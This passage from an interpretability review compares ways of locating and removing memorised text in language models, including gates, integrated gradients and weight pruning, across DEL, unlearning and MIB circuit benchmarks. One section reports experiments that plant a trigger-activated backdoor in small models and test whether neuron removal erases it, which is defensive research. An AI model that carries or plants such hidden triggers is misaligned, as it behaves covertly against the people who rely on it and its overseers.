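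After the neurons selected by the gates are switched off, the model still predicts about 42% of the target's tokens. That figure isn't the share of the memory that survives, because a competent language model can guess many tokens of a text it has never seen, especially when it is given the true words so far. Chang and colleagues don't report how well a similar model that hadn't memorised these sequences would predict them, so we can't tell how close 42% is to complete forgetting. The score can also overstate how well the model still recites the text verbatim, since a single wrong token spoils a recitation.

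### Damage at equal erasure

Chang and colleagues conclude that IG is best at preserving other text. But they compare methods at the same number of removed neurons, which favours methods that erase little of the target, and random choice most of all. Comparing selections that erase similar amounts of the target is more informative, and the gates' top 0.1% erases about as much as IG's top 0.5%.

| Model | Selection | Target | Other memorised text | Rise in perplexity |
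|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Gates, 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | IG, 0.5% | 32.3 | 4.9 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Gates, 0.1% | 29.0 | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-2.8B | IG, 0.5% | 30.3 | 2.1 | 0.18 |
| GPT2-XL | Gates, 0.1% | 34.6 | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| GPT2-XL | IG, 0.5% | 40.8 | 3.4 | 0.05 |

IG still erases slightly more in each pair. We can roughly correct for this by drawing a straight line between IG's results at 0.1% and 0.5% and reading off the damage at the gates' level of erasure. IG's damage to other memorised text would then be about 4.4 points in Pythia-6.9B (against 3.8 for the gates), 2.0 in Pythia-2.8B (against 3.7) and 2.9 in GPT2-XL (against 2.4). So IG is clearly more specific in Pythia-2.8B and slightly less specific in the other two models, and most of its apparent advantage comes from erasing less.

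The small gaps in Pythia-6.9B and GPT2-XL could be noise, since Chang and colleagues tested for significance only on the target. On the target, the gates beat IG in all six combinations of model and selection size, and Slimming beat IG in five.

The comparison also stops at about 30 to 40 points of erasure, because IG never erases more than that. Beyond that range, the gates become much less selective. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the first 0.1% of neurons takes 29.2 points off the target and 3.8 off other memories. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% takes another 28.5 points off the target and another 10.9 off other memories. IG might become equally unselective if it removed enough neurons to erase 57 points, but nobody has reported that experiment on these sequences.

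Selection methods differ in how much they damage other memories, even at equal erasure. In all three models, selecting neurons by activation size at 0.5% erases less of the target than IG and damages other memories more.

### Why leave-one-out does not win

Leave-one-out tests neurons by removing them one at a time, but it lowers the target less than the gates do in both models. In GPT2-XL at 0.5%, leave-one-out takes 46.1 points off the target, compared with 40.8 for IG and 57.1 for the gates. In Pythia-2.8B, it takes off 25.9 points, compared with 30.3 for IG and 53.2 for the gates. Chang and colleagues infer that the effect of removing single neurons does not reliably predict the effect of removing many at once.

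A neuron that contributes to the behaviour can still score zero if it has a backup. Even without a backup, it can score low because the score is a change in loss, and the loss hardly changes for tokens the model is very sure of.

Suppose a memorised text contains two tokens, A and B, and the model has only one alternative to each. The margin is the logit of the correct token minus that of the alternative. It is 1 for A (a probability of 0.73) and 6 for B (0.998). Seven neurons each add 0.5 to A's margin, and seven others each add 2 to B's. Removing one of A's neurons raises the loss on A by 0.16, while removing one of B's raises the loss on B by only 0.016, although it reduces the margin by four times as much.

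If we can remove seven neurons, leave-one-out picks all seven of token A's. Removing three of them would have been enough to make the model get A wrong, so removing the other four is unnecessary, and the model still gets token B right. It would be better to remove three of A's neurons and four of B's, which makes the model get both tokens wrong.

This problem affects gate training less. When many gates are partly or fully closed, B's margin shrinks enough that B's neurons have a visible effect on the loss.

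### How a mask trained to keep a text can delete it

Chang and colleagues train both masks with the keep loss, which does not require the text to disappear when the selected neurons are switched off. Yet both masks do better than the other methods on the removal test.

Sufficiency and necessity come apart less often when a behaviour needs many neurons together. Suppose ten neurons support a token equally, and the model gets it right as long as at least $m$ of them are on. The keep loss opens $m$ neurons and closes the others. Removing those $m$ leaves $10 - m$, so the token is lost if

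$$10 - m < m,$$

which means $m > 5$. If the token needs eight of the ten neurons, removing the selected eight leaves two, and the model fails. If it needs only four, removing the selected four leaves six, and the model still gets it right. A keep mask therefore works for deletion when the behaviour needs more than half of the support available for it.

Exact recitation may often be like this, because the model has to produce one particular wording out of many plausible ones. Selecting a fixed percentage of neurons can also help, because if $\lambda$ leaves too few gates open to reach that percentage, the selection adds more neurons, some of which may be backups.

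It remains possible that gates trained with a destroy loss would do better on DEL. Chang and colleagues did not try one.

### Poems, addresses and planets

For each sequence memorised by GPT2-XL, Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons the gates had selected and measured the model's accuracy on every other sequence. This often damaged memory of related texts. Erasing one mailing address also damages others. Poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfere with one another, as do the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets.

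Either the method fails to isolate the neurons for one text, or GPT2-XL uses the same neurons for several texts. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect quotations from different poems and books, so the model may have seen these texts together in training. The other methods also fail to separate the same groups of texts, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent.

But all five methods compute their scores from the target sequence alone, so a neuron that supports one address can get the same score as a neuron that supports every address. The methods might therefore miss a more specific set of neurons, even if one exists. One could look for such a set by training gates to remove one address while preserving the others. Success would mean that the methods were responsible for the poor specificity, while repeated failure with different seeds and settings would make neurons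 shared between addresses the more likely explanation.

The purpose also determines whether damage to related texts counts as an error. Someone deleting one person's address from a model wants to keep other people's addresses, but someone who wants the model to stop reciting a poet's work may not mind losing several poems at once.

Zeroing a neuron could do extra damage by feeding later layers an abnormal value. Zeroing random neurons is almost harmless, but the selected neurons may have larger activations. Chang and colleagues did not repeat the benchmark with mean ablation.

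They checked whether removing neurons from a single layer works better. In GPT2-XL, 0.1% of every layer but the lowest comes to about 300 neurons. With IG's ranking, removing those 300 across 47 layers erased more of the target than removing the top 300 from any single layer except the bottom one, where the removal also badly damaged other memories. With rankings by leave-one-out and activation size, removing the 300 across layers worked better than removing five times as many from one layer, again except near the bottom.

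This suggests that natural memories are spread over many layers, which makes it more reasonable to select the same percentage from each, but it doesn't show that they are spread evenly. The top 300 neurons of one layer include many with low scores, so spreading the selection across layers would help even if some layers mattered much more than others.

### The cost of each method

Chang and colleagues timed the methods on one sequence in Pythia-6.9B, using a single graphics card.

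| Method | Time for one sequence |
|---|---|
| Activation size | 0.3 seconds |
| Slimming | 12 seconds |
| Hard-concrete gates | 1 minute |
| IG | 43 minutes |
| Leave-one-out | 8.5 hours |

For 500 test sequences, the gates take a little over 8 hours, IG about 15 days, and leave-one-out about 177 days, which is why Pythia-6.9B has no leave-one-out result. The time for the gates excludes tuning, which IG hardly needs.

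These timings don't show that learning a mask is faster than integrating gradients in general. IG took 43 minutes because this implementation uses separate paths, which need 30,720 gradient evaluations per sequence, at about 12 a second. At that rate, Arora, Wu and colleagues' single path of 10 backward passes would take about a second. It would also produce different scores, so DEL's results for IG may not apply to it.

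### Removing weights instead of neurons

Setting a neuron to zero removes its whole output vector, which in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 entries. If only some of those entries help to store a text, removing single weights should do less damage. Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, compare the two approaches. They take the five neuron-level methods from Chang and colleagues' code and add six methods that remove weights. Four of those six matter here:

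- **Greedy** removes one weight at a time, choosing the one with the largest gradient on a loss that combines memorised text and other text.
- **Durable** removes the weights in each layer that have the largest gradients on the memorised text.
- **Subnet** fixes the number of weights to remove and trains a mask, with a straight-through estimator, to raise the loss on the memorised text.
- **Balanced Subnet** adds a term to Subnet's objective that keeps the loss on other text low.

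Sakarvadia and colleagues use the Pythia sequences that Chang and colleagues collected, but they edit the model once, rather than separately for each sequence, and count how many sequences it can still reproduce exactly. Before editing, Pythia-2.8B reproduces only 53.5% of them exactly, because Chang and colleagues allowed small errors when collecting them. Sakarvadia and colleagues report the best run of each method and leave out IG and leave-one-out on these models because of the computation they require.

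| Method | Pythia-2.8B: recited | Perplexity | Pythia-6.9B: recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 53.5% | 22.0 | 89.3% | 19.5 |
| Hard-concrete gates | 8.7% | 31.8 | 13.7% | 27.0 |
| Slimming | 31.9% | 23.2 | 58.0% | 20.1 |
| Activation size | 8.9% | 27.9 | 7.1% | 25.5 |
| Greedy | 4.4% | 32.4 | 1.4% | 34.6 |
| Durable | 6.9% | 35.5 | 6.1% | 33.1 |
| Subnet | 9.9% | 30.1 | 3.2% | 29.4 |
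| Balanced Subnet | 9.1% | 23.0 | 6.5% | 22.7 |

Selecting neurons by activation size works better than the gates here, the reverse of the result on DEL. In Pythia-6.9B it leaves fewer sequences intact and raises perplexity less. But this task, unlike DEL, involves removing hundreds of texts in one edit, so it helps to select neurons that matter for many of them. Activation size may be good at finding such neurons, since on DEL it damaged other memories more than its erasure of the target would justify. A single wrong token also breaks exact recitation, so general damage to the model lowers the number of intact sequences too.

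Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that removing weights works better than removing neurons. On perplexity, this is true only of Balanced Subnet. The other weight-level methods in the table raise perplexity in Pythia-6.9B more than any neuron-level method does. One of them, Greedy, also takes ten hours to run.

The most useful comparison is between Subnet and Balanced Subnet, which differ only in the protecting term. Adding it lowers perplexity in Pythia-6.9B from 29.4 to 22.7, but raises recitation from 3.2% to 6.5%. In Pythia-2.8B, both figures improve. Much of Balanced Subnet's success therefore comes from the protecting term. None of the neuron-level methods had such a term, although Chen, Hu and colleagues added one to gates on neurons in their work on private information. The weight-level methods could also select from all the model's weights, including those in attention blocks, whereas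 the neuron-level methods were limited to the feed-forward layers. The experiment therefore varies the size of the unit, the objective and the editable part of the model at the same time.

### Backdoors in small models

Sakarvadia and colleagues also trained small models with planted memories, which let them include IG and leave-one-out. In one set-up, they altered some training sequences at random positions. In another, they planted a backdoor that required the model to repeat one fixed token after a trigger. The table shows results for a four-layer model trained on Wikipedia text.

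| Method | Altered text: recited | Perplexity | Backdoor: works | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 13.1% | 56.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Hard-concrete gates | 0% | 69.9 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Slimming | 0% | 62.1 | 100% | 63.0 |
| IG | 0% | 64.5 | 100% | 63.1 |
| Activation size | 0% | 58.9 | 100% | 63.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 57.3 | 100% | 63.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 0% | 57.2 | 0% | 71.9 |

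On the altered text, leave-one-out does the least damage of the neuron-level methods and the gates do the most. This order is again nearly the reverse of the one on DEL, so a ranking of methods from one removal test does not hold for a different model and kind of memory.

No neuron-level method removes the backdoor from this model. Perplexity barely changed in the reported runs, so they hardly altered the model. Sakarvadia and colleagues chose the run with the lowest sum of the percentage changes in memorisation and perplexity, adding a penalty of 100 if memorisation did not change. Under that rule, a run that removed the backdoor completely would have been chosen unless it roughly tripled perplexity. The methods therefore selected either the wrong neurons or neurons the model needs to predict text well.

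Part of the backdoor may lie outside the feed-forward layers. Once the model has produced the fixed token, attention heads could keep copying it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a small model trained on number sequences, four of the five neuron-level methods weakened a similar backdoor, and three of them removed it almost entirely.

### Stories are harder to remove than random strings

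Ghosal and colleagues tested whether the type of text affects how cleanly it can be removed. They trained a model with 344 million parameters on 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 stories that appeared 128 times each. In a second version, they attached random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. They ran hard-concrete gates and IG on the trained models, removed varying percentages of neurons, and measured the loss on the repeated text and on new stories.

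Both methods raised the loss on the repeated text, but neither removed it without also damaging the model. IG generally did less damage than the gates. IG was highly effective on the random strings but much less effective on the ordinary stories, where both methods also did more damage. Ghosal and colleagues present these results as curves. They had tuned the gates for low damage, which can favour poor selections. The difference between stories and random strings is more informative than the difference between methods, because it appears with both methods.

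One proposed explanation is entanglement, meaning that a model stores an ordinary story with the same features it uses for language in general. The supporting proof covers a simple linear network, where training settles on the solution with the smallest weights.

Keeping weights small favours sharing features. Suppose a story activates ten shared features and one feature unique to it, all with strength 1, and memorising the story requires changing an output by 1. The network can put a weight of 1 on the unique feature, which adds 1 to the sum of squared weights. Or it can put a weight of 1/11 on each of the eleven features, which adds only $11 \times (1/11)^2 \approx 0.09$. But removing the second solution disturbs features the network needs for other texts.

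The calculation ignores the other texts the network has to fit, and the proof requires a shared solution that fits them all. A transformer is also far from a linear network. The proof makes entanglement plausible but does not establish that it happens in GPT2-XL or Pythia.

Removing a memory can damage other behaviour even when exactly the right neurons are selected. Ghosal and colleagues reserved some neurons in each layer, trained those only on repeated stories, and trained the rest on the other stories. Removing the reserved neurons raised the loss on new stories, and the increase grew as training went on. The other neurons had learned while the reserved ones were active and had come to depend on them.

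Memorisation sinks are an alternative that changes the original training. In the small model, 70% of the feed-forward neurons are shared and always active. The other 30% form a pool, with a different fixed subset active for each story. Because any pool neuron is often off, the shared neurons learn to work without it. Removing the whole pool after training left the loss on new stories about the same as after ordinary training. The loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to roughly 66% of its level in a model that had never memorised them. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the pool closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories.

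A model can therefore store much of its memorised text separately without becoming worse at language. The selection methods are probably not the only cause of the collateral damage, since the same kind of text can be removed with less damage when training has kept it separate. The approach requires labels for repeated documents before training starts, so it can't be used on a model that is already trained.

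### Do located components stay relevant?

Some researchers use a selection to decide which parts of a model to train further, and freeze the rest. This assumes that the parts that matter now will still matter after that training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tested the assumption on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. They used Edge Pruning, which puts hard-concrete gates on connections, to locate weight matrices in attention heads and feed-forward blocks.

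They fine-tuned each model on a target task, such as arithmetic, while trying to preserve its performance on general science questions. They remeasured the causal effect of every connection at 20 points in each of ten passes through the data and added up the changes. The effects shifted considerably, even on a task where the model started with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention shifted much more than those involving feed-forward blocks.

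They then compared training only 800 located components with training 800 random ones, keeping the same ratio of attention to feed-forward components. Both did better on arithmetic than training the whole model, but the located components had no substantial advantage over the random ones, so the benefit seems to come from training fewer components, regardless of which ones. Results improved clearly when they instead used components located in an already fine-tuned model, which supports the idea that the original selection had become outdated. This helps explain the problem more than it solves it, because locating those components requires fine-tuning the model first.

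The unlearning comparison is closer to deletion. One target was biology knowledge from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The other was induction, the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention. In the table, "forgotten" is the error rate on the target task, and "retained" is accuracy on the science questions.

| Components trained | Biology: forgotten | Retained | Induction: forgotten | Retained |
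|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| 800 random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| 800 located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Locating the components helps by about two points on biology and by less than one on induction. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes the difference to the slower drift of feed-forward blocks, which are thought to store most of a model's factual knowledge. The results fit this explanation, but the gaps are small and there is only one task of each kind.

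The result is mildly encouraging for feed-forward neurons, but it isn't direct evidence about single neurons. A feed-forward matrix in Mistral-7B is shared by thousands of neurons, and its total effect could stay the same while some neurons come to contribute more and others less. Drift also matters less if we only switch neurons off, because the weights haven't changed since the neurons were selected. If someone fine-tunes the model first, it would be safer to select the neurons again.

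## Do the selected units preserve the behaviour on their own?

Removing the selected neurons shows whether a behaviour needs them. Circuit benchmarks instead use the keep test, in which only the selected units work normally. Training with the keep loss optimises the gates for this condition, so learned gates should have an advantage. In practice, they often do well with large selections and poorly with small ones.

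### Running the test with a contrasting prompt

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) so that researchers could compare selection methods on the same tasks. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, adding or subtracting small numbers, and answering multiple-choice questions about colours or school science. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark doesn't test every model on every task, so it has 12 combinations of model and task, counting addition and subtraction separately.

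Every prompt has a contrasting partner. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the answer is "Mary". If Mary gives the apple instead, the answer is "John". The test has three steps:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but give each unit outside the selection its stored value.
3. Measure $m$, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

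Mueller and colleagues convert $m$ into the keep score from the first section, which they call faithfulness, $f(S)$. It measures how far the selection moves $m$ from its value with nothing selected, $m(\varnothing)$, towards its value in the intact model.

When no units are selected, the model behaves as if it had read the contrasting prompt, so $m(\varnothing)$ is usually negative. A faithfulness of 0 means that none of the original preference remains, and 1 means that the preference is as strong as in the intact model.

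A unit with the same activation on both prompts has no effect on this score, so the selection can leave out a neuron that makes the model predict a name on both.

### CPR and compactness

Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the selection leaves out units that push towards the wrong answer. Suppose one group of units adds 5 to $m$ on the original prompt and $-5$ on the contrasting one, while a second group adds $-2$ and $2$. The intact model then has $m = 3$, and with nothing selected $m = -3$. If we select only the first group, the second group keeps its contrasting values and adds 2, so $m = 7$ and

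$$f = \frac{7-(-3)}{3-(-3)} \approx 1.67.$$

MIB measures faithfulness at ten sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100% of the model's connections. Its integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(S_k)\,dk,$$

where $S_k$ is the selection that contains a share $k$ of the connections. Joining the ten points with straight lines gives the 50% selection a weight of 0.4 in the total. The four selections of 1% or less together have a weight of only 0.014.

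A second score, the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area under $|1 - f|$, so it penalises a method for exaggerating the preference. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on MIB, suggests CPR for finding units that help the model perform a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on that task, including unwanted behaviour.

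Arora and colleagues introduced compactness because CPR can hide failures at small sizes. They replace faithfulness with $A(k)$, the share of test prompts on which the model still prefers the original answer to the contrasting one. They also measure size on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{Compactness} = \frac{1}{\log k_{\max} - \log k_{\min}}\int A(k)\,d(\log k).$$

On MIB's ten sizes, the range from 0.1% to 1% now counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%.

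A hypothetical method A fully preserves the preference with 0.1% of the connections, while a hypothetical method B preserves none of it until it has 20% of them, and then doubles the preference.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness at 0.1% to 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Faithfulness at 20% and 50% | 1 | 2 |
| Faithfulness at 100% | 1 | 1 |
| CPR (higher is better) | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| CMD (lower is better) | 0 | 0.75 |
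| Compactness (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Method B scores better on CPR, even though Method A found a small set of units. Compactness also has a weakness, because it ignores how strong the preference is. If $m$ runs from $-3$ to 3, any faithfulness above 0.5 gives the right answer, so a selection that recovers 51% of the preference counts as much as one that recovers all of it.

### Learned masks and patching on MIB

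Mueller and colleagues select connections from one attention head or feed-forward block to a later one that reads its output. They learn a mask with uniform gradient sampling, Li and Janson's method, which draws gate values evenly between 0 and 1. They compare this mask with several rankings of the connections. Exact patching gives one connection at a time its contrasting value and measures the change in $m$. Attribution patching estimates all those changes at once, using input times gradient. Two versions of integrated gradients (IG) each use five points. One moves the embeddings from those of the contrasting prompt to those of the original and lets the change carry through every layer, while the other uses a separate path for each layer.

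The mask needs too much memory for the larger models, so it has results for only three combinations.

| Method | Names, GPT-2: CPR | CMD | Names, Qwen: CPR | CMD | Colours, Qwen: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Exact patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
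| IG, one path | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
| IG, path per layer | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |

The mask's training loss rewards matching the intact model, which gives a CPR of about 1, so its low CPR on names isn't a failure. On CMD, the mask is about as good as IG on names and clearly worse on colours. MIB has 10,000 training prompts for names but only 110 for colours. A mask has a free parameter for every connection, so it may overfit a small training set, although one comparison isn't enough to establish that.

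Exact patching has the best scores for GPT-2 but does much worse for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for it because it is slow, which may explain some of the difference. They also point out that the effect of replacing single connections may not predict the effect of replacing many together, which matches what happened to leave-one-out on memorised text.

Arora and colleagues ran a similar test on whole heads and blocks. Replacing one unit at a time in a normal run gave an average CPR of 1.15. Restoring one unit at a time in a run on the contrasting prompt gave 0.28, about the same as a random order. We would expect this if many units work only together, since restoring one member of an AND group changes nothing.

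Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit for completing names, and measured how well each method separates the circuit's connections from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the learned mask scored 0.74, and the two versions of IG scored 0.71 and 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than a random order, which scored 0.44. Learned masks therefore don't generally outperform IG on either kind of evidence in MIB.

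The replacement value can matter more than the method. Circuit-model distance (CMD) for attribution patching rose from 0.03 to 0.29 when Mueller and colleagues ranked GPT-2's connections using mean activations instead of activations from contrasting inputs, but still used the contrasting activations for testing.

None of these results concern neurons in the sense used here. MIB scores "neurons", but it uses the term for any entry of a hidden vector. For a feed-forward block, it ranks the entries of the output $o$ instead of those of the hidden vector $h$.

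### Hard-concrete gates on connections

Edge Pruning, the method by Bhaskar and colleagues, puts a hard-concrete gate on each connection. If $a_u$ is the current output of component $u$ and $a'_u$ is its output on the contrasting prompt, a later component $v$ reads

$$\sum_u \big(z_{uv}\,a_u + (1-z_{uv})\,a'_u\big).$$

Each pair of components has its own gate, so an attention head's output can reach one later block but not another. A single gate on the head would affect every later component in the same way.

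Arora and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on all 12 combinations, training for 5,000 steps with a target of closing 99% of the connections. The table gives average scores on the validation prompts, including scores for their own method, [Matryoshka Attribution](#can-the-tuning-be-avoided), which learns one ranking for all sizes.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| IG, 10 points | 1.61 | 0.94 |
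| Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, equally likely budgets | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, more small budgets | 6.29 | 0.92 |

Edge Pruning also has a higher CPR (3.17, 2.21 and 3.44) than exact patching (2.30, 1.21 and 0.85) on the three combinations above, though the two sets of scores come from different prompts.

Edge Pruning's results vary by model, which its average CPR doesn't show. It beats IG on all three tasks with GPT-2 and Qwen, and on two of the three with Llama, where it loses narrowly on names. With Gemma, it loses clearly on all three. Arora and colleagues used one learning rate and one target throughout, so Gemma may have needed other settings.

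Edge Pruning has worse compactness than IG on every combination. The target explains only part of this difference. A mask that worked perfectly with 1% or more of the connections and failed below that would still have a compactness of 0.72, so the selections must often fail at sizes the mask was trained to handle.

### Single feed-forward neurons

For single neurons, Arora and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 8B on eight tasks. Four test subject-verb agreement, and four involve arithmetic with numbers, months, weekdays or hours. Each feed-forward neuron counts as a separate unit at each token. Each learned method in the table was trained for 5,000 steps, and the gradient rankings used about the same number of backward passes. The scores are averages over the eight tasks, calculated from the published results for each.

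| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Input times gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| IG, 10 points | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Hard-concrete gates | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| Mask without noise, L1 penalty | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, equally likely budgets | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution, more small budgets | 3.90 | 0.62 |

The hard-concrete gates (which Arora and colleagues call Node Pruning) have about twice the CPR of IG and less than a third of its compactness. They are less compact than even input times gradient, the ranking in the table that takes the least compute. IG is much better for finding a few neurons that preserve subject-verb agreement.

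This weakness is specific to small units. When the candidates were whole heads and blocks, the gates averaged 0.38 in compactness, compared with 0.27 for input times gradient, which nearly failed on the arithmetic tasks. IG still scored higher than both, at 0.50.

The gates' sparsity target probably contributes to their poor result on neurons. The target is to close 90% of the gates, but most of the compactness score comes from selections far smaller than the remaining 10%. To make those selections, we have to rank the gates that training left open, and no part of the loss trains the gates to be ranked within that group.

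Training at many sparsity levels addresses this problem. Arora and colleagues tried it on MIB's 12 combinations with whole heads and blocks. For each selection size, they used a mask that fits within it. The gates' average CPR was 0.44 below Matryoshka Attribution's with a single sparsity target and 0.21 below with a sweep over targets, though with the sweep the gates scored higher on two combinations. The sweep also improved compactness, but it stayed below Matryoshka Attribution's.

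The sweep trains up to nine masks for 3,000 steps each, or up to 27,000 steps in total, which is about 50 times the 500 steps that Matryoshka Attribution takes. Even without a sweep, the gates take six times as many steps. These figures are for heads and blocks, so we can't infer from them how much a sweep would improve the selection of single neurons.

Learning an order also helps less on neurons than its CPR suggests. Without learning, Matryoshka Attribution has a CPR of 1.51 and a compactness of 0.60, almost the same as IG. Learning with equally likely budgets raises CPR to 6.22 but lowers compactness to 0.56. Only the version trained more often on small budgets beats IG on compactness, by about 0.02.

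### What a score of 5.6 means

MIB has a public leaderboard with hidden test prompts. Arora and colleagues report that their method leads it when selecting connections, with an average of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It beats the runner-up on every combination of task and model, by 46% to 343%.

An average CPR of 5.6 means that the selected connections exaggerate the original preference several times over. Their average CMD must be at least 4.6, because the average distance from 1 cannot be smaller than the distance of the average from 1. A random order has a CMD of about 0.74. Connections with such a large CPR are useful for strengthening an answer, but they are a poor model of how the intact network produces it.

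Arora and colleagues train their learned methods to maximise the logit difference, which has no upper limit and which CPR also measures. Any difference in CPR between these methods and MIB's own learned mask therefore mostly reflects their different training objectives. Researchers also emphasise different scores. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues report CMD when they test a gradient ranking on MIB.

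The group that proposed the leading method also proposed the compactness score and tuned the competing masks. Its comparisons call for some caution, because a method's inventors have more reason to find good settings for it than for its rivals. But the group doesn't control the leaderboard's prompts, and CPR comes from other researchers. Compactness doesn't look tailored to the group's method either, because the method's standard version scores worse than IG on both neurons and connections.

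### Better gradient rankings

Rankings have also improved. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), introduced by Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, changes how gradients flow backwards through a transformer so that the scores reflect some interactions between components.

It mainly targets redundancy inside attention. An attention head gives every earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose the weights on three tokens are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the tokens carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.99. If we remove the first token's score, softmax moves most of its weight to the second token, and the output is still 0.98. Removing both scores brings it to 0. This is an OR arrangement, and the ordinary gradient with respect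 to the first score is only

$$0.495 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0) \approx 0.005.$$

During the backward pass only, GIM recomputes the weights at a temperature of 2. This makes them more equal (about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066) and raises the gradient to about 0.015. The correction is a heuristic. Edin and colleagues assume that an intervention affects all the redundant scores together, which won't always be true.

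GIM makes two other changes. Layer normalisation rescales activations to a standard size, so removing one component's contribution amplifies the others. GIM treats the scaling factor as fixed so that this compensation doesn't hide the component's effect. It also corrects double counting where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 produces $4 \times 3 = 12$ and $5 \times 3 = 15$, their product is 180. Input times gradient estimates the effect of removing the input as 360, because it counts the full product once for each factor. GIM halves the gradient and gets 180.

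On MIB's connections, GIM has an average CPR of 2.13, compared with 1.56 for IG with one path, and it scores higher on every task and model. It needs one backward pass per prompt instead of five. Their CMD scores are about the same. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM better distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones, since the selections for CMD use the size of each score but ignore its sign.

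The gain depends on the type of unit. When Arora and colleagues selected whole heads and blocks, GIM had a CPR of 1.31, compared with 1.30 for IG with 10 points, but its compactness was lower (0.42 against 0.47). For single neurons, they tested AttnLRP, a related method that also halves gradients at multiplications. It had a slightly higher CPR than IG but a lower compactness (0.54 against 0.60).

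Combining the two approaches may also help. Edin and colleagues report that an ensemble of an IG ranking and a learned mask has a CPR of 2.23, 1.88 and 1.22 on the three combinations where MIB tested a mask. These scores are higher than those of either kind of method alone in MIB's results.

### Why memorised text gives a different answer

In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, gates usually found more planted neurons than IG did and erased more of a memorised text. On the circuit benchmarks, IG is much better than hard-concrete gates at finding small sets that preserve a behaviour. Several differences between the experiments could explain this reversal.

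One difference is that Chang and colleagues tuned their gates on sequences like those in the test and then selected at most 1% of the neurons. The gates in the neuron comparison had a single target of 10% open, though the score depended mostly on much smaller selections. The gates' compactness of 0.19 may therefore reflect the target more than the hard-concrete distribution. The mask without noise has much the same weakness, which also suggests that the distribution isn't the main cause.

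The amount and role of the data differ too. Chang and colleagues train a new mask for every text and test it on that same text, so they want it to fit the particular wording closely. A benchmark mask is trained on from 110 to more than 30,000 prompts and tested on new ones, so fitting details of the training prompts can hurt its performance. Flexible methods with hundreds of thousands of parameters can fit such details more easily, which is an advantage when testing on the same text but a risk when testing on new prompts.

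The replacement values favour IG on the benchmarks because its path runs from the contrasting prompt to the original, the two states that the keep test mixes. With one path for the whole model, IG also measures gradients while every layer is partly changed. Chang and colleagues instead scale one layer up from zero while the other layers work normally, although their removal test switches off neurons in nearly all layers together. The choice of path is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because on most MIB tasks IG had a similar CMD whether it used one path per layer or one for the whole model.

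The behaviours and scores also differ greatly. Reciting a passage requires dozens of correct tokens, each chosen from the whole vocabulary, and the model is nearly certain of every one. The benchmarks measure only which of two answers the model prefers. A few neurons that differ between the prompts may be enough to settle that preference, and their combined effect may be close to the sum of their separate effects, so a ranking would lose little by ignoring interactions. Erasing a passage tests the effect of removing the selected neurons, so success doesn't imply that those neurons could recite the passage on their own.

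Finally, the units differ even when both experiments use feed-forward neurons. Chang and colleagues give each neuron one gate for the whole passage, while Arora and colleagues can keep a neuron at the subject of a sentence and replace it everywhere else. Selecting neurons separately at each position makes smaller selections possible, but it multiplies the number of gates that training has to rank in a fixed number of steps. IG scores all the units from the same backward passes.
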